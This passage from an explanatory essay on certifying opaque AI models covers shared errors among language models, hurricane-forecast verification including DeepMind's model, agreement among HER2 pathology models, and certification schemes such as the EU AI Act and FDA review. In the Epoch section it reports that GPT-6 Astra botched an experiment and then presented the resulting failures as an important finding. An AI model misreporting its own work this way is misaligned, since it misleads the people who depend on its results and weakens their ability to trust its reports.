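Someone choosing a second model to check a first would like it to be accurate and to err differently, and may have to trade one against the other. Gorbett and colleagues, whose contradiction check catches some shared errors without an answer key, also worked out how much each property contributes. If two models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, both accept it with probability

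p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the overlap added by correlation. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and r is 0.3, both accept 4% + 4.8% = 8.8% of them. Reducing r to 0.2 would lower this to 7.2%, while keeping r at 0.3 and reducing each model's error rate to 15% would lower it to about 6.1%.

Gorbett and colleagues compared models' stated answers with the judgments of probes, simple classifiers that judge a claim from a model's internal activity. At matched acceptance rates, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims in their stated answers and 9.1% according to one kind of probe. Nearly all of this drop came from greater accuracy, which reduced the overlap expected from independent errors from 9.3% to 5.4%. The overlap due to correlation between the models' errors fell only from 4.0%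 to 3.7%.

Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with the same probe. But the rate at which both models accepted false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose slightly. A certifier who accepted weaker models to get variety could end up with more shared errors.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

A correlation describes two models at a time, but a user with many models also needs to know how often they are all wrong on the same question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls this rate β. When every model's answer is wrong, neither a vote nor a program that picks one model for each question can return the right answer, so the accuracy of these methods cannot exceed 1 − β. The limit doesn't apply to methods that can produce an answer none of the models gave.

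Chen proves that correlations between pairs of models do not determine β when there are three or more models. A four-question test shows why. The table lists which of three models, A, B and C, get each question wrong in two imaginary cases.

| Question | Wrong in case 1 | Wrong in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
| 3 | A and C | C |
| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |

In both cases each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on exactly one, so every correlation is zero. But in case 1 some model is always right, so β is 0, while in case 2 β is 25%. The majority vote is right on one question in case 1 and on three in case 2. A certifier who saw only accuracies and correlations could not distinguish the two cases. The effective number of models is therefore a useful summary, but it doesn't replace counting what the whole group gets right.

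Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 330 questions from MATH-500, a mathematics test. All 67 models got the same 17 questions (5.2%) wrong, so a perfect method of choosing among their answers would have scored 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%. A standard statistical model that Chen fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.1% of questions. This prediction was probably too low because every model fails on a few questions for a shared reason, which hardly affects the correlation between any two models. The gap between the predicted and actual rates grew as Chen added models.

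On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, 52 models answered all 130 questions, and for every question at least one of them was right. This makes choosing between models look more promising than it is, because with so many models, one will nearly always be right by luck. If all 52 guessed at random among four options, they would all miss a question only about once in three million times. Chen gave models 79 of the same questions without the options and had five language models grade the replies. Every model was wrong on ten of the questions (12.7%). Lucky guesses are less of a problem in most medical forecasts than in a test of 52 models, but a certifier should still test models on questions in the form that users will ask.

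The counts are small. With 17 failures in 330 questions, the 95% confidence interval for β runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, and for the ten science questions it runs from 6.2% to 22.0%. The answer key could also be wrong for some of the 17.

Chen trained a program to choose among 15 models for each question in a mixture of easier tests. It achieved only 9% of the available improvement over the best single model, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, three different models of similar accuracy beat three separate answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

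### Hard questions and faulty answer keys

Errors can also coincide because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and several models each get 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right, with independent errors within each half. Each model is right 70% of the time overall. If errors were independent across the whole test, two models would both be wrong on 9% of questions. They are both wrong on 13%, which gives a correlation of 0.19 between their errors even though no two models share a blind spot.

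Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the two leaderboards using item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each question's difficulty and each candidate's ability together. Once they allowed for difficulty, the correlations shrank greatly, and some turned slightly negative.

In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone and found almost no correlation among them beyond what difficulty explained. As they added other companies' models to the analysis, correlation among the OpenAI models appeared. The method infers difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions that expose it simply look hard. Shared error is therefore hardest to detect when the models are most alike. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty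 can explain away any pattern of shared errors.

Jo and colleagues could not decide between the two explanations for Helm. They concluded that some of the shared error on HuggingFace was real, because the models there fell into two clusters that matched their developers and families better than their strengths in particular subjects.

Difficulty can instead be measured from outside the models, as Kohli did using disagreement among the hundred human annotators. This disagreement explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected if the models' errors were independent, or 13.5% with finer categories. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. This is good evidence that the models share errors that people don't find hard to avoid, but it doesn't rule out that the items were hard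 for language models of any design.

Shared errors make a vote less trustworthy even when they don't come from a shared blind spot. In the example of easy and hard questions, the models have no blind spot in common, but a majority of five would be right on 99% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, or about 75% overall, compared with 84% if their errors were fully independent. The cause of shared errors matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If the cause is a blind spot, a differently built model may correct them. If the patient's file has too little information for anyone to predict the outcome, adding models won't help, and the certifier should warn users about that kind of patient.

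Faulty answer keys are a more serious worry for tests on which models do well. MMLU, the question set that Helm used, contains a fair number of mistakes. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that a re-examination flagged 374 of 5,984 questions, or 6.25%. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 60 of which have the wrong answer in the key, and two models independently give the true answer to 95% of the questions. Both will give the true answer to about 54 of the 60 faulty questions, and these will be scored as shared errors. They will both be wrong on only about two of the other 940. This could explain some of the similarity that Kim and colleagues found among the most accurate models.

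Faulty answer keys do not fully explain why models make the same mistakes, though. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by methods less sensitive to extreme cases. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between models' stated answers on simple curated statements with almost no labelling mistakes.

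### What a certifier could demand

To certify a group of models as well as each member, a certifier could start by asking for every model's answer to every test case, since average scores don't show which cases the models get wrong together. It could then measure directly how often the majority is right, how often the models agree on a wrong answer, and how often every model is wrong. These measurements don't require any assumptions about whether the models' errors are independent, and they already include the effect of some cases being harder than others.

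Someone should then check by hand the cases that every model got wrong, since errors in the answer key would show up there. These cases will usually be few. The answer key should not come from another model. When Kim and colleagues used a model as the key, it inflated the scores of less accurate models by marking mistakes they shared with it as correct. Models from the same developer as the key model often gained the most.

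To judge whether a group of models shares a blind spot, the certifier would need to compare it with models outside the group. Following the advice of Jo and colleagues, it should state in advance which kinds of agreement it expects, then calculate the correlations with and without adjusting for difficulty. If the two results differ, it should look for the reason, for instance by checking whether the models cluster by developer. It could also ask sellers which base models and training data they used, but the matching Google and Writer models are a reason to compare the answers as well.

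A certifier may have too few cases with known outcomes to do all this. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a test that needs no outcomes. They collected replies from 38 language models to 100 open-ended prompts. For each pair of models, they used file compression to measure how much structure the replies shared, since texts built in the same way take up less space when compressed together. They then scrambled the texts to estimate how much of this measure the replies' length and mix of characters could explain, and subtracted that amount.

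Pairs of models whose replies shared less structure also chose the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated tests, after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The correlation was weak, averaging −0.22, and it shrank to about −0.11 when Tieman and Markou used a stronger measure of meaning. They also took majority votes within the 200 most varied groups of five models, which gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally accurate groups. A certifier could compare reply structure to decide which models to try together, but the improvement is too small for this to replace counting actual failures. The comparison also requires long written replies, so it would not work on models that return a single probability.

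A certifier needs many cases to show that models rarely fail together. If a group of models never fails together on 300 cases, the certifier can be 95% confident that the true rate of joint failure is below about 1%. In the fertility study, the five models' predictions matched for only 23 patients. Even if all 23 had been correct, the certifier could be 95% confident only that unanimous predictions would be wrong for less than about 12% of future patients.

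## Whether a track record can be built and relied on

How quickly a certifier can collect enough cases depends on how soon the outcomes are known. If a model predicts where a hurricane will be on Friday, anyone can check on Friday. A fertility clinic waits weeks for a pregnancy test, and a prediction that a prisoner will not reoffend within two years takes two years to confirm. Some outcomes are never known because people act on the prediction. If a judge refuses to release a prisoner whom a model rates as high-risk, nobody finds out whether that prisoner would have reoffended. Forecasts don't affect a hurricane's path, so hurricanes are close to ideal for building a track record.

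### How the Hurricane Center keeps score

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts tropical storms and hurricanes in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. Every six hours during a storm, it predicts the storm's position and maximum wind speed at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, its staff compare the forecasts with the "best track", their final reconstruction of each storm's path and strength. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give the results for 2025 and explain the scoring rules:

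- An original forecast stays in the record even if the Center issued a special update soon afterwards.
- Comparisons between models use only the occasions on which all of them made a forecast, so no model gains by skipping difficult storms.
- Many models finish running after the Center's deadline. The Center takes the previous run of such a model, shifts it to match the storm's current position and scores that version, because forecasters had nothing newer.
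- The Center compares errors with those of a simple baseline, which for storm tracks uses only the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms.

The last rule produces a measure called skill. If the baseline's average error is e_b and the forecast's is e_f, then

skill = 100 × (e_b − e_f)/e_b

In 2025, several Atlantic storms strengthened unusually fast. The Center's five-day forecasts of wind speed were off by 20.4 knots on average, 50% more than in the previous five years. But the baseline's error nearly doubled, from 19.9 to 37.8 knots, so the Center's skill rose from 32% to 46%. Someone who looked only at the Center's errors would have concluded that its forecasters had got worse. A medical model could also seem to get worse when a hospital begins to admit more complicated patients.

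Even here, the right answer depends partly on judgment. Analysts smooth the best track, so it can differ by five to ten miles or more from where the storm was at a given hour. That difference matters little when a five-day forecast is off by 160 nautical miles (a nautical mile is about 1.15 miles), but it matters more when a 12-hour forecast is off by 20 nautical miles.

The Center also uses its record to tell the public how far to trust each forecast. It draws a cone around the predicted path, wide enough at each point to have contained two-thirds of its errors over the past five years. For the Atlantic in 2026, the cone extends 62 nautical miles on either side of the predicted position at two days and 200 at five days. A clinic could similarly report a model's past errors alongside each prediction.

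### Testing new models and blending old ones

Before forecasters rely on a new model, the National Hurricane Center tests it with its developers and then runs it experimentally through a variety of storms. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett described 2024 and 2025 as years of learning about the new AI models and building trust in them. The Center first used AI-based models in its live forecasts in the 2025 season.

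These AI models learn patterns from decades of past weather data and use them to estimate what comes next, whereas conventional models start from current conditions and solve the equations that govern the atmosphere. Hogsett considers the two kinds complementary because they make different types of errors. Forecasters also find the AI models harder to understand. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry says that nobody knows why the AI models get a forecast right or wrong.

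The Center seldom has to pick one model, because it also uses consensus models, which combine the forecasts of several others. Some are plain averages, while one, HCCA, weights its members by past performance and adjusts for their usual biases. Human forecasters then decide on the official forecast. From 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic track forecasts were about as skilful as the three best consensus models. The best individual model, the conventional European one, had about 5% less skill at most lead times. Combining models therefore works better here than in most of the language-model studies, perhaps because the Center has long records to use in choosing and correcting its models.

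### DeepMind's record in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind's hurricane model became available partway through the 2025 season. The table gives average track errors in nautical miles for the forecast times that all the compared models covered.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Atlantic: HCCA | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: HCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
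| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 26.3 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 57.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 81.5 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 121.3 |

Lowry told Meszaros that DeepMind's model was by far the best-performing computer model meteorologists had ever seen. In the Center's report, Cangialosi and colleagues write only that it "slightly outperformed" the official Atlantic forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. "Slightly" may understate the difference, since the model's errors were 15% to 18% smaller at every lead time from 24 to 72 hours. But at five days it did worse than both the official forecast and HCCA. In the eastern Pacific, there was almost no difference at one day, but the model was far ahead at four and five days.

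DeepMind's wind speed forecasts were less impressive. In the Atlantic they were about as accurate as the official forecasts at most lead times, and in the eastern Pacific they were less accurate at all eight.

The sample is smaller than the number of forecasts suggests. The Atlantic comparison includes 193 forecasts at 12 hours but only 59 at five days. The Center makes forecasts every six hours, so many of them concern the same storm and tend to be wrong in the same way. DeepMind's model missed the first two of the season's 13 named Atlantic storms, so the record covers at most 11. One badly forecast storm could account for the model's small deficit at five days.

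Comparing the official forecast with DeepMind's is also not purely a test of people against a machine, because forecasters could see DeepMind's earlier runs, which probably made the official forecast more accurate. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the Center also knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials must plan evacuations around them.

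The model's lead grew in 2026. Local 10 reported figures that James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, had compiled for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days. Its wind-speed forecasts were again about as good as the official ones, and HCCA did best. These results are preliminary, and Franklin compiled them before any Atlantic hurricane had formed that year. The Center published its final report on 2025 in March 2026, so its final figures for 2026 are probably months away.

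### Hurricane Isaias

In October, models disagreed about where Isaias, the season's first Atlantic hurricane, was heading. Conventional models at first predicted southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Isaias struck near Destin, in the Panhandle, on 9 October as a Category 2 storm.

*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reported an early analysis by HurriLab, a weather technology company that Hogsett founded after leaving the Center. HurriLab scored ensembles, which are sets of runs that show a range of possible outcomes, on their track error and on how closely their runs agreed. DeepMind's ensembles came first, followed by AI ensembles from the European weather centre and from the American forecasting system, GFS. The conventional European and American ensembles came a distant third, with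 track errors more than double the five-year average. They also predicted landfall at least a day too late, while DeepMind's ensembles predicted its timing to within a few hours three days ahead.

Both conventional systems wrongly predicted a western landfall, so their agreement was misleading. The AI models also agreed with one another, and they were right. Counting models before landfall would have settled little, because the result would have depended mostly on how many of each kind someone included.

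The Center's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros that forecasters handle such conflicts by blending the best models, both AI and conventional. When the models form two groups, the drawback is that the blend might not match either group's top prediction. The midpoint between southeastern Louisiana and Destin, for example, is near the Alabama coast. Weighting the models by past performance would have moved the blend towards DeepMind's forecast. Every six hours, forecasters could also compare each model's recent short-range forecasts with the storm's actual path. A fertility patient's doctor gets no such partial results before the treatment ends.

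Brennan said that DeepMind's model was less accurate than the Center's blended forecast in predicting how strong Isaias would become. A forecaster who relied on DeepMind for everything would have had a better forecast of the storm's track but a worse one of its wind speed.

One storm is little evidence about which model is better. Suppose either that two models are equally good, so each is closer to the truth in half of all storms, or that one is better and is closer in 70% of them. If that model wins in a single storm, the likelihood ratio in favour of its being better is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, which barely changes the odds. Seven wins in ten storms would give a ratio of only about 2.3, while 70 wins in 100 would give about 3,700. A large margin of victory counts for more than a narrow one, but one dramatic success can still be misleading.

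Hogsett likewise discouraged people from judging a new tool by a single success or failure. The AI models identified the likely track and strength of 2025's Hurricane Melissa very early, but he noted that conventional models had done better in other cases.

### When nobody has the right answer

Breast cancer specialists have a harder time building a track record. They test tumours for HER2, a protein that promotes growth, by staining a tissue sample and scoring it 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+. For years the test was mainly used to find tumours with high levels of HER2. Newer drugs can also help some patients with lower levels, so the difference between a 0 and a 1+ may now affect treatment.

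The Digital PATH project gave the same 1,124 slide images, from 733 patients at a hospital in Antwerp, to ten AI models from nine developers. *Agreement Across 10 Artificial Intelligence Models in Assessing HER2 in Breast Cancer*, by McKelvey, Torres-Saavedra and colleagues, reports the results. Seven of the models used the standard four scores, giving 21 pairs to compare. The table gives the median agreement between two models.

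| Scores compared | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All four scores | 65.1% | 0.51 |
| 0 or anything higher | 85.6% | 0.57 |
| 0 and 1+, or 2+ and 3+ | 79.9% | 0.59 |
| 3+ or anything lower | 97.3% | 0.86 |

Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement that would occur by chance. If two models agree on a share pₒ of cases and chance alone would produce a share pₑ, then kappa is

(pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

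The chance-adjusted agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance. The adjustment matters because most tumours are not 3+. If two models each gave a 3+ to a random 12% of slides, they would agree on whether a slide was 3+ for 79% of slides, mainly because both would call most slides something else.

Friends of Cancer Research, which ran the project, reports 97% consensus on 3+ assessments in *New Digital PATH Project Manuscript Describes Agreement*. That figure includes all the slides that both models placed below 3+. ASCO AI in Oncology's *HER2 Scoring Interpretation Concordance Across Computational Pathology Models* uses a stricter measure and reports that when one model scored a slide 3+, another did so 88% of the time. For 1+, the figure was 60%. Agreement on strong expression was therefore good, but lower than 97% suggests.

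One pair of models that McKelvey and colleagues present in detail agreed on only 514 of 1,110 slides, or 46%. The first model scored 400 slides as 0, and the second scored 124 as 0. The second gave the higher score on 575 of the 596 slides where they disagreed. If the disagreements had come from random mistakes, each model would have given the higher score about half the time. The models probably detected much the same staining but used different cutoffs between scores.

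The other results support this explanation. The models largely agreed about how many cancer cells each slide contained, so McKelvey and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to how the models judged the staining. A hospital could make the two models agree more often by changing one model's cut-offs, but it would still need to know which cut-offs were right.

Nobody can say for certain which scores are right at the lower levels. McKelvey and colleagues write that these levels have no universally accepted reference standard and no threshold tied to patient outcomes. Three breast pathologists scored the same slides, and their median agreement with one another was 70.4%, only somewhat higher than the models'. Using one pathologist's scores as the answer key would favor models that shared that pathologist's habits. Disagreement usually sets a lower limit on the number of errors, but even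 that limit is doubtful here because it assumes that each slide has one right score.

Experts could settle the matter by agreement. Discoveries in Health Policy's *New International Consensus Criteria for HER2 Low & Ultralow* (2025) describes recommendations for reporting the lower categories, made on behalf of several pathology organisations. Friends of Cancer Research's *Digital PATH Project* lists a public meeting in February 2025 on how to build a reference dataset. With clear rules and a set of agreed slides, a certifier could test whether a model scores tumours the way specialists have agreed it should. But the test wouldn't show that the specialists had put the line where patients start to benefit from a drug.

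That requires knowing what happened to patients after treatment. Song, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-detected HER2 strong-positive tumor proportion predicts FISH positivity and treatment response*, compared a HER2 analyser's results with a genetic test and with patients' response to treatment. The analyser comes from Lunit, where several of the researchers work. Treatment outcomes take much longer to observe than a hurricane's, and they are incomplete. If doctors give a drug only to patients who score 1+ or higher, they never learn whether it would have helped those who scored 0. A trial would have to treat some of these patients to find out.

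### Whether a record carries over to other tasks

Even a long and reliable record on one task may not show how well a model will do on a related one. The European weather centre's AI model predicted storm tracks well in 2025, but Local 10 reports that it predicted the same storms' wind speeds less accurately than a simple estimate from past storms.

The research group Epoch AI has looked for a similar gap in language models. It combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also gives models tasks from its own work, such as planning research or designing charts, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. In November 2026, Hong reported results for six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the index, but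 GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. No model met the standard for employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) suggests why benchmarks can mislead. Benchmarks tend to include tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Real work also requires judgment about what matters. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it gave them too little room to answer, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

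An overall index can also hide the fact that each model is stronger in a different field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164.

Epoch's tasks also have limits. The October round had only 11, and they reflect the needs of one research group. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. The two results are compatible because the tests cover different work. An organisation choosing between the two models would learn more from testing them on a few dozen of its own past tasks than from either ranking.

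Passing a test on one narrow task can justify relying on a model for that task. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates chart-making, and people still do the rest. This is close to certifying the model for a single stated task.

### Updates, changed conditions and rare failures

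Developers often replace a model before it has built much of a track record. Lowry told Meszaros that updates to AI weather models take months or even weeks, whereas conventional models get an update once a year at best. A record collected over two hurricane seasons may therefore describe a model that nobody uses any more.

Epoch's results suggest how much an update can matter. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 65% on the work tasks. If the two rounds are comparable, Fable's next version scored 17 points higher and Astra's did not improve. Yet both rose on the index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.2 a score of 174, well above the earlier versions, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it. A user who relied on the index would have expected both new versions to do better work.

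A certifier can still make some use of a model's track record after the model is updated. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and was wrong on 5% of a large set of cases. The certifier runs the new version on the same cases, and 2% of the answers change. The new version's error rate on those cases can be at most 7%, because each changed answer adds at most one error. If 30% of the answers change, the limit is 35%, and the old record gives little assurance about the new version. When the outcomes of the old cases are on file, the certifier can score the new version directly.

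Old cases are a weaker test if the developer already knew the outcomes. In August 2026, the European weather centre introduced a correction for its AI model's wind forecasts. According to Local 10, the correction cut the model's errors on 2025 storms to a third. That is promising, but the developers made the correction after those storms, and it applied only to the single-run version of the model. Forecasters mostly use the ensembles, which still underestimated storms. HurriLab found that all of DeepMind's current versions did almost equally well on Isaias, which offers some reassurance about updates, though Isaias was only one storm.

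It also has to be clear exactly which model a record belongs to. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) tracked changes to the company's published table of scores. On one mathematics test, the score for Anthropic's rival Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. OpenAI also said that a higher score for its own older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came from a reasoning level it did not sell. The Hurricane Center avoids this confusion by collecting forecasts before the outcome and scoring every model by the same rules.

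A model's track record may not hold when conditions change, even if the model stays the same. The Center's track forecasts are more accurate for strong storms than for weak ones, so a model tested in a season of strong storms may do worse the following year if the storms are weaker. All the Digital PATH slides came from one laboratory and one type of scanner, and the models might agree less on slides from elsewhere. AI weather models may also be more vulnerable than conventional ones to conditions unlike any in their training data, although their early success with Melissa, a Category 5 hurricane, is evidence against a general failure on extreme storms.

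Rare failures are the hardest to find. If a model goes badly wrong in one storm out of 100, it has a 0.99¹¹, or about 90%, chance of getting through a first season of 11 storms without such a failure. A clean first season would therefore be almost no evidence that the fault did not exist. A certifier would need about 300 cases to rule out a 1% failure rate. At the Atlantic's average of 14 named storms a year, collecting them would take about 21 years, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

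Average scores can also hide how a model handles rare but dangerous events. The Center therefore separately scores forecasts of rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. This happened 23 times in the Atlantic in 2025. The score is the number of correct warnings divided by the total of correct warnings, missed events and false alarms. It leaves out the many times a model correctly predicted no rapid intensification, so a model cannot score well by never giving a warning. On storms from 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts scored higher than the models the Center compared them with. A medical certifier could score predictions of a rare complication the same way if it pooled cases from many hospitals.

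### Scoring without outcomes

When outcomes are missing, a certifier can still look for contradictions between a model's answers, as Gorbett and colleagues did with pairs of claims. The same check works for probabilities. Suppose a model gives a treatment a 0.7 chance of success and, in reply to a separate question, a 0.5 chance of failure. The true chances must add up to 1, but these add up to 1.2, so at least one answer is off by 0.1 or more, whatever the true chances are.

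Some checks also work on models that return only a single number, and they don't require waiting for the outcome. A tester can give the model the same patient's file twice, once with her weight in pounds and once in kilograms. If the prediction changes from 0.7 to 0.3, at least one prediction must be wrong by 0.2 or more. A tester can also compare related predictions. The chance of pregnancy after one embryo transfer cannot be higher than the chance after up to three, so a model that predicts otherwise has made a mistake.

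These checks can reveal that a model is bad, but passing them does not show that it is good. For example, a model that gave every patient a 0.5 chance of success and a 0.5 chance of failure would pass the first two checks but be useless.

Hurricane forecasts can be judged on both consistency and accuracy. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's predicted track jumped about from one run to the next, while the Center's official forecast moved gradually east. Someone judging by steadiness alone would have preferred the official forecast, but Franklin's figures showed that DeepMind's had substantially smaller track errors overall. Steadiness still had some value, since Franklin thought the official forecast settled on the correct track sooner and with more consistent timing.

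Agreement between models is another substitute, but models can make the same mistake, as the conventional ensembles did with Isaias. Grading by experts, as at Epoch, works when people can recognise good work once they see it. It works less well for a prediction about a patient, because an expert who finds the prediction plausible may share the model's assumptions.

A certifier can rely less on substitutes for outcomes by storing cases until the outcomes are known. For HER2, it could keep the slide images, record each model's score before treatment and add the patient's response years later. The original models would be out of date by then, but their successors could score the same slides, as long as no developer had used those slides for training.

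## Who could issue and withdraw a certificate

A certifier should be a permanent institution, because it has to store cases for years, score each new version of a model and warn the public when one fails. No institution does all of this for opaque models in general, but several already do part of it. Their certificates and audits differ in what they cover. A certificate can cover the quality of a developer's procedures, the safety of a product for a stated use, or the reliability of a model's predictions on a stated kind of case.

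A patient with two conflicting forecasts mainly needs to know how reliable each model is. Good procedures make an accurate model more likely but don't guarantee one. A product that predicts poorly can be safe if doctors catch its mistakes, and a reliable model can be unsafe if a clinic uses it on the wrong patients.

| Scheme | What it mainly covers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard | Procedures | Private certification firms |
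| Illinois's AI safety law, from 2028 | Procedures | An auditor that the developer hires |
| IEEE CertifAIEd, an engineering association's programme | Ethical qualities of a product, such as privacy | Assessors with IEEE training |
| EU AI Act | Safety, including procedures | The developer or, for some products, an outside body |
| US medical device review | Safety and effectiveness for a stated use, with some evidence of reliability | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
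| ClinGen's recommendations | Reliability on a stated kind of genetic variant | Researchers who calibrate the tools |

### Audits of procedures

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for how organisations manage their AI work. It requires them to assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and correct faults. The International Organization for Standardization writes the standard, but private firms issue the certificates, usually for three years with a check each year. They can withdraw a certificate if the organisation stops complying. A company could meet every requirement and still sell a model that is wrong a third of the time, provided it had measured and managed that risk.

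Illinois will apply the same kind of check to the largest AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, takes effect in January 2027, and its audit requirement follows a year later. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also hire an independent auditor each year to determine whether they have "substantially complied". California and New York require similar frameworks but no independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

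The law provides some protection against auditors who favor the developer. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the bill that the legislature passed. Under that bill, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must also give the auditor access to the materials needed for the audit. But developers may redact the audit reports, so the public may see only part of them, and no state body has an explicit right to unredacted copies (DLA Piper, 2026).

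A more basic weakness is that the auditor checks each developer against a framework the developer wrote. A developer with a vague framework could pass more easily than one that made demanding promises. Akerman compares the law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. Illinois will not judge which models or outputs are good, so a failed audit doesn't withdraw a model from use. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those amounts are at most 0.2% and 0.6% of the revenue of any company subject to audits.

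Procedures still matter because some failures never appear in tests of the model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes a gap in one of the company's classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content) that Anthropic didn't notice for eleven months. An auditor would probably have missed it too by reading only the written rules, but could have found it by checking whether the classifier was running.

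### Reviews of products

Ross saw the beginnings of a credentialing process in the work of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Its CertifAIEd programme assesses particular AI products for transparency, accountability, privacy and bias. This comes closer to assessing the model itself than ISO/IEC 42001 does, but the certificate does not show how often predictions are right.

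The European Union's AI Act has more force, because developers must show that a "high-risk" system conforms to the law before they sell it. High-risk systems include many medical devices and some tools for predicting crime. Developers must manage risks, use suitable data, allow for human oversight and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no general minimum.

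For many high-risk uses, such as hiring, developers carry out this conformity assessment themselves. If the AI is in a medical device that already needs outside examination, a notified body assesses it. This is an organisation that a national authority has approved to examine products. Where the Act's own outside examination applies, the notified body can see the training data and, if other checks are insufficient, request access to the trained model. Its certificates last at most four or five years, depending on the system, and it can suspend or withdraw them sooner. The rules for listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, and the rules for AI in medical devices and other regulated products until as late as August 2028.

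The FDA has the longest experience with medical AI and has authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices. Most reached the market after the company showed that its device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. For a program that reads scans, the evidence usually includes a test against a reference standard, which measures how many diseased patients it catches and how many healthy ones it wrongly flags. Of the general schemes, this comes closest to certifying predictions. But equivalence is a modest standard, because two programs can both be equivalent to the same older device and still make mistakes on different patients.

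Opacity affects whether the FDA reviews a product. American law exempts some software that advises doctors if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Opaque models do not qualify, so the law already treats opacity as a reason for outside testing, though not for a ban. This is close to Ross's position.

### Licensing AI as a doctor

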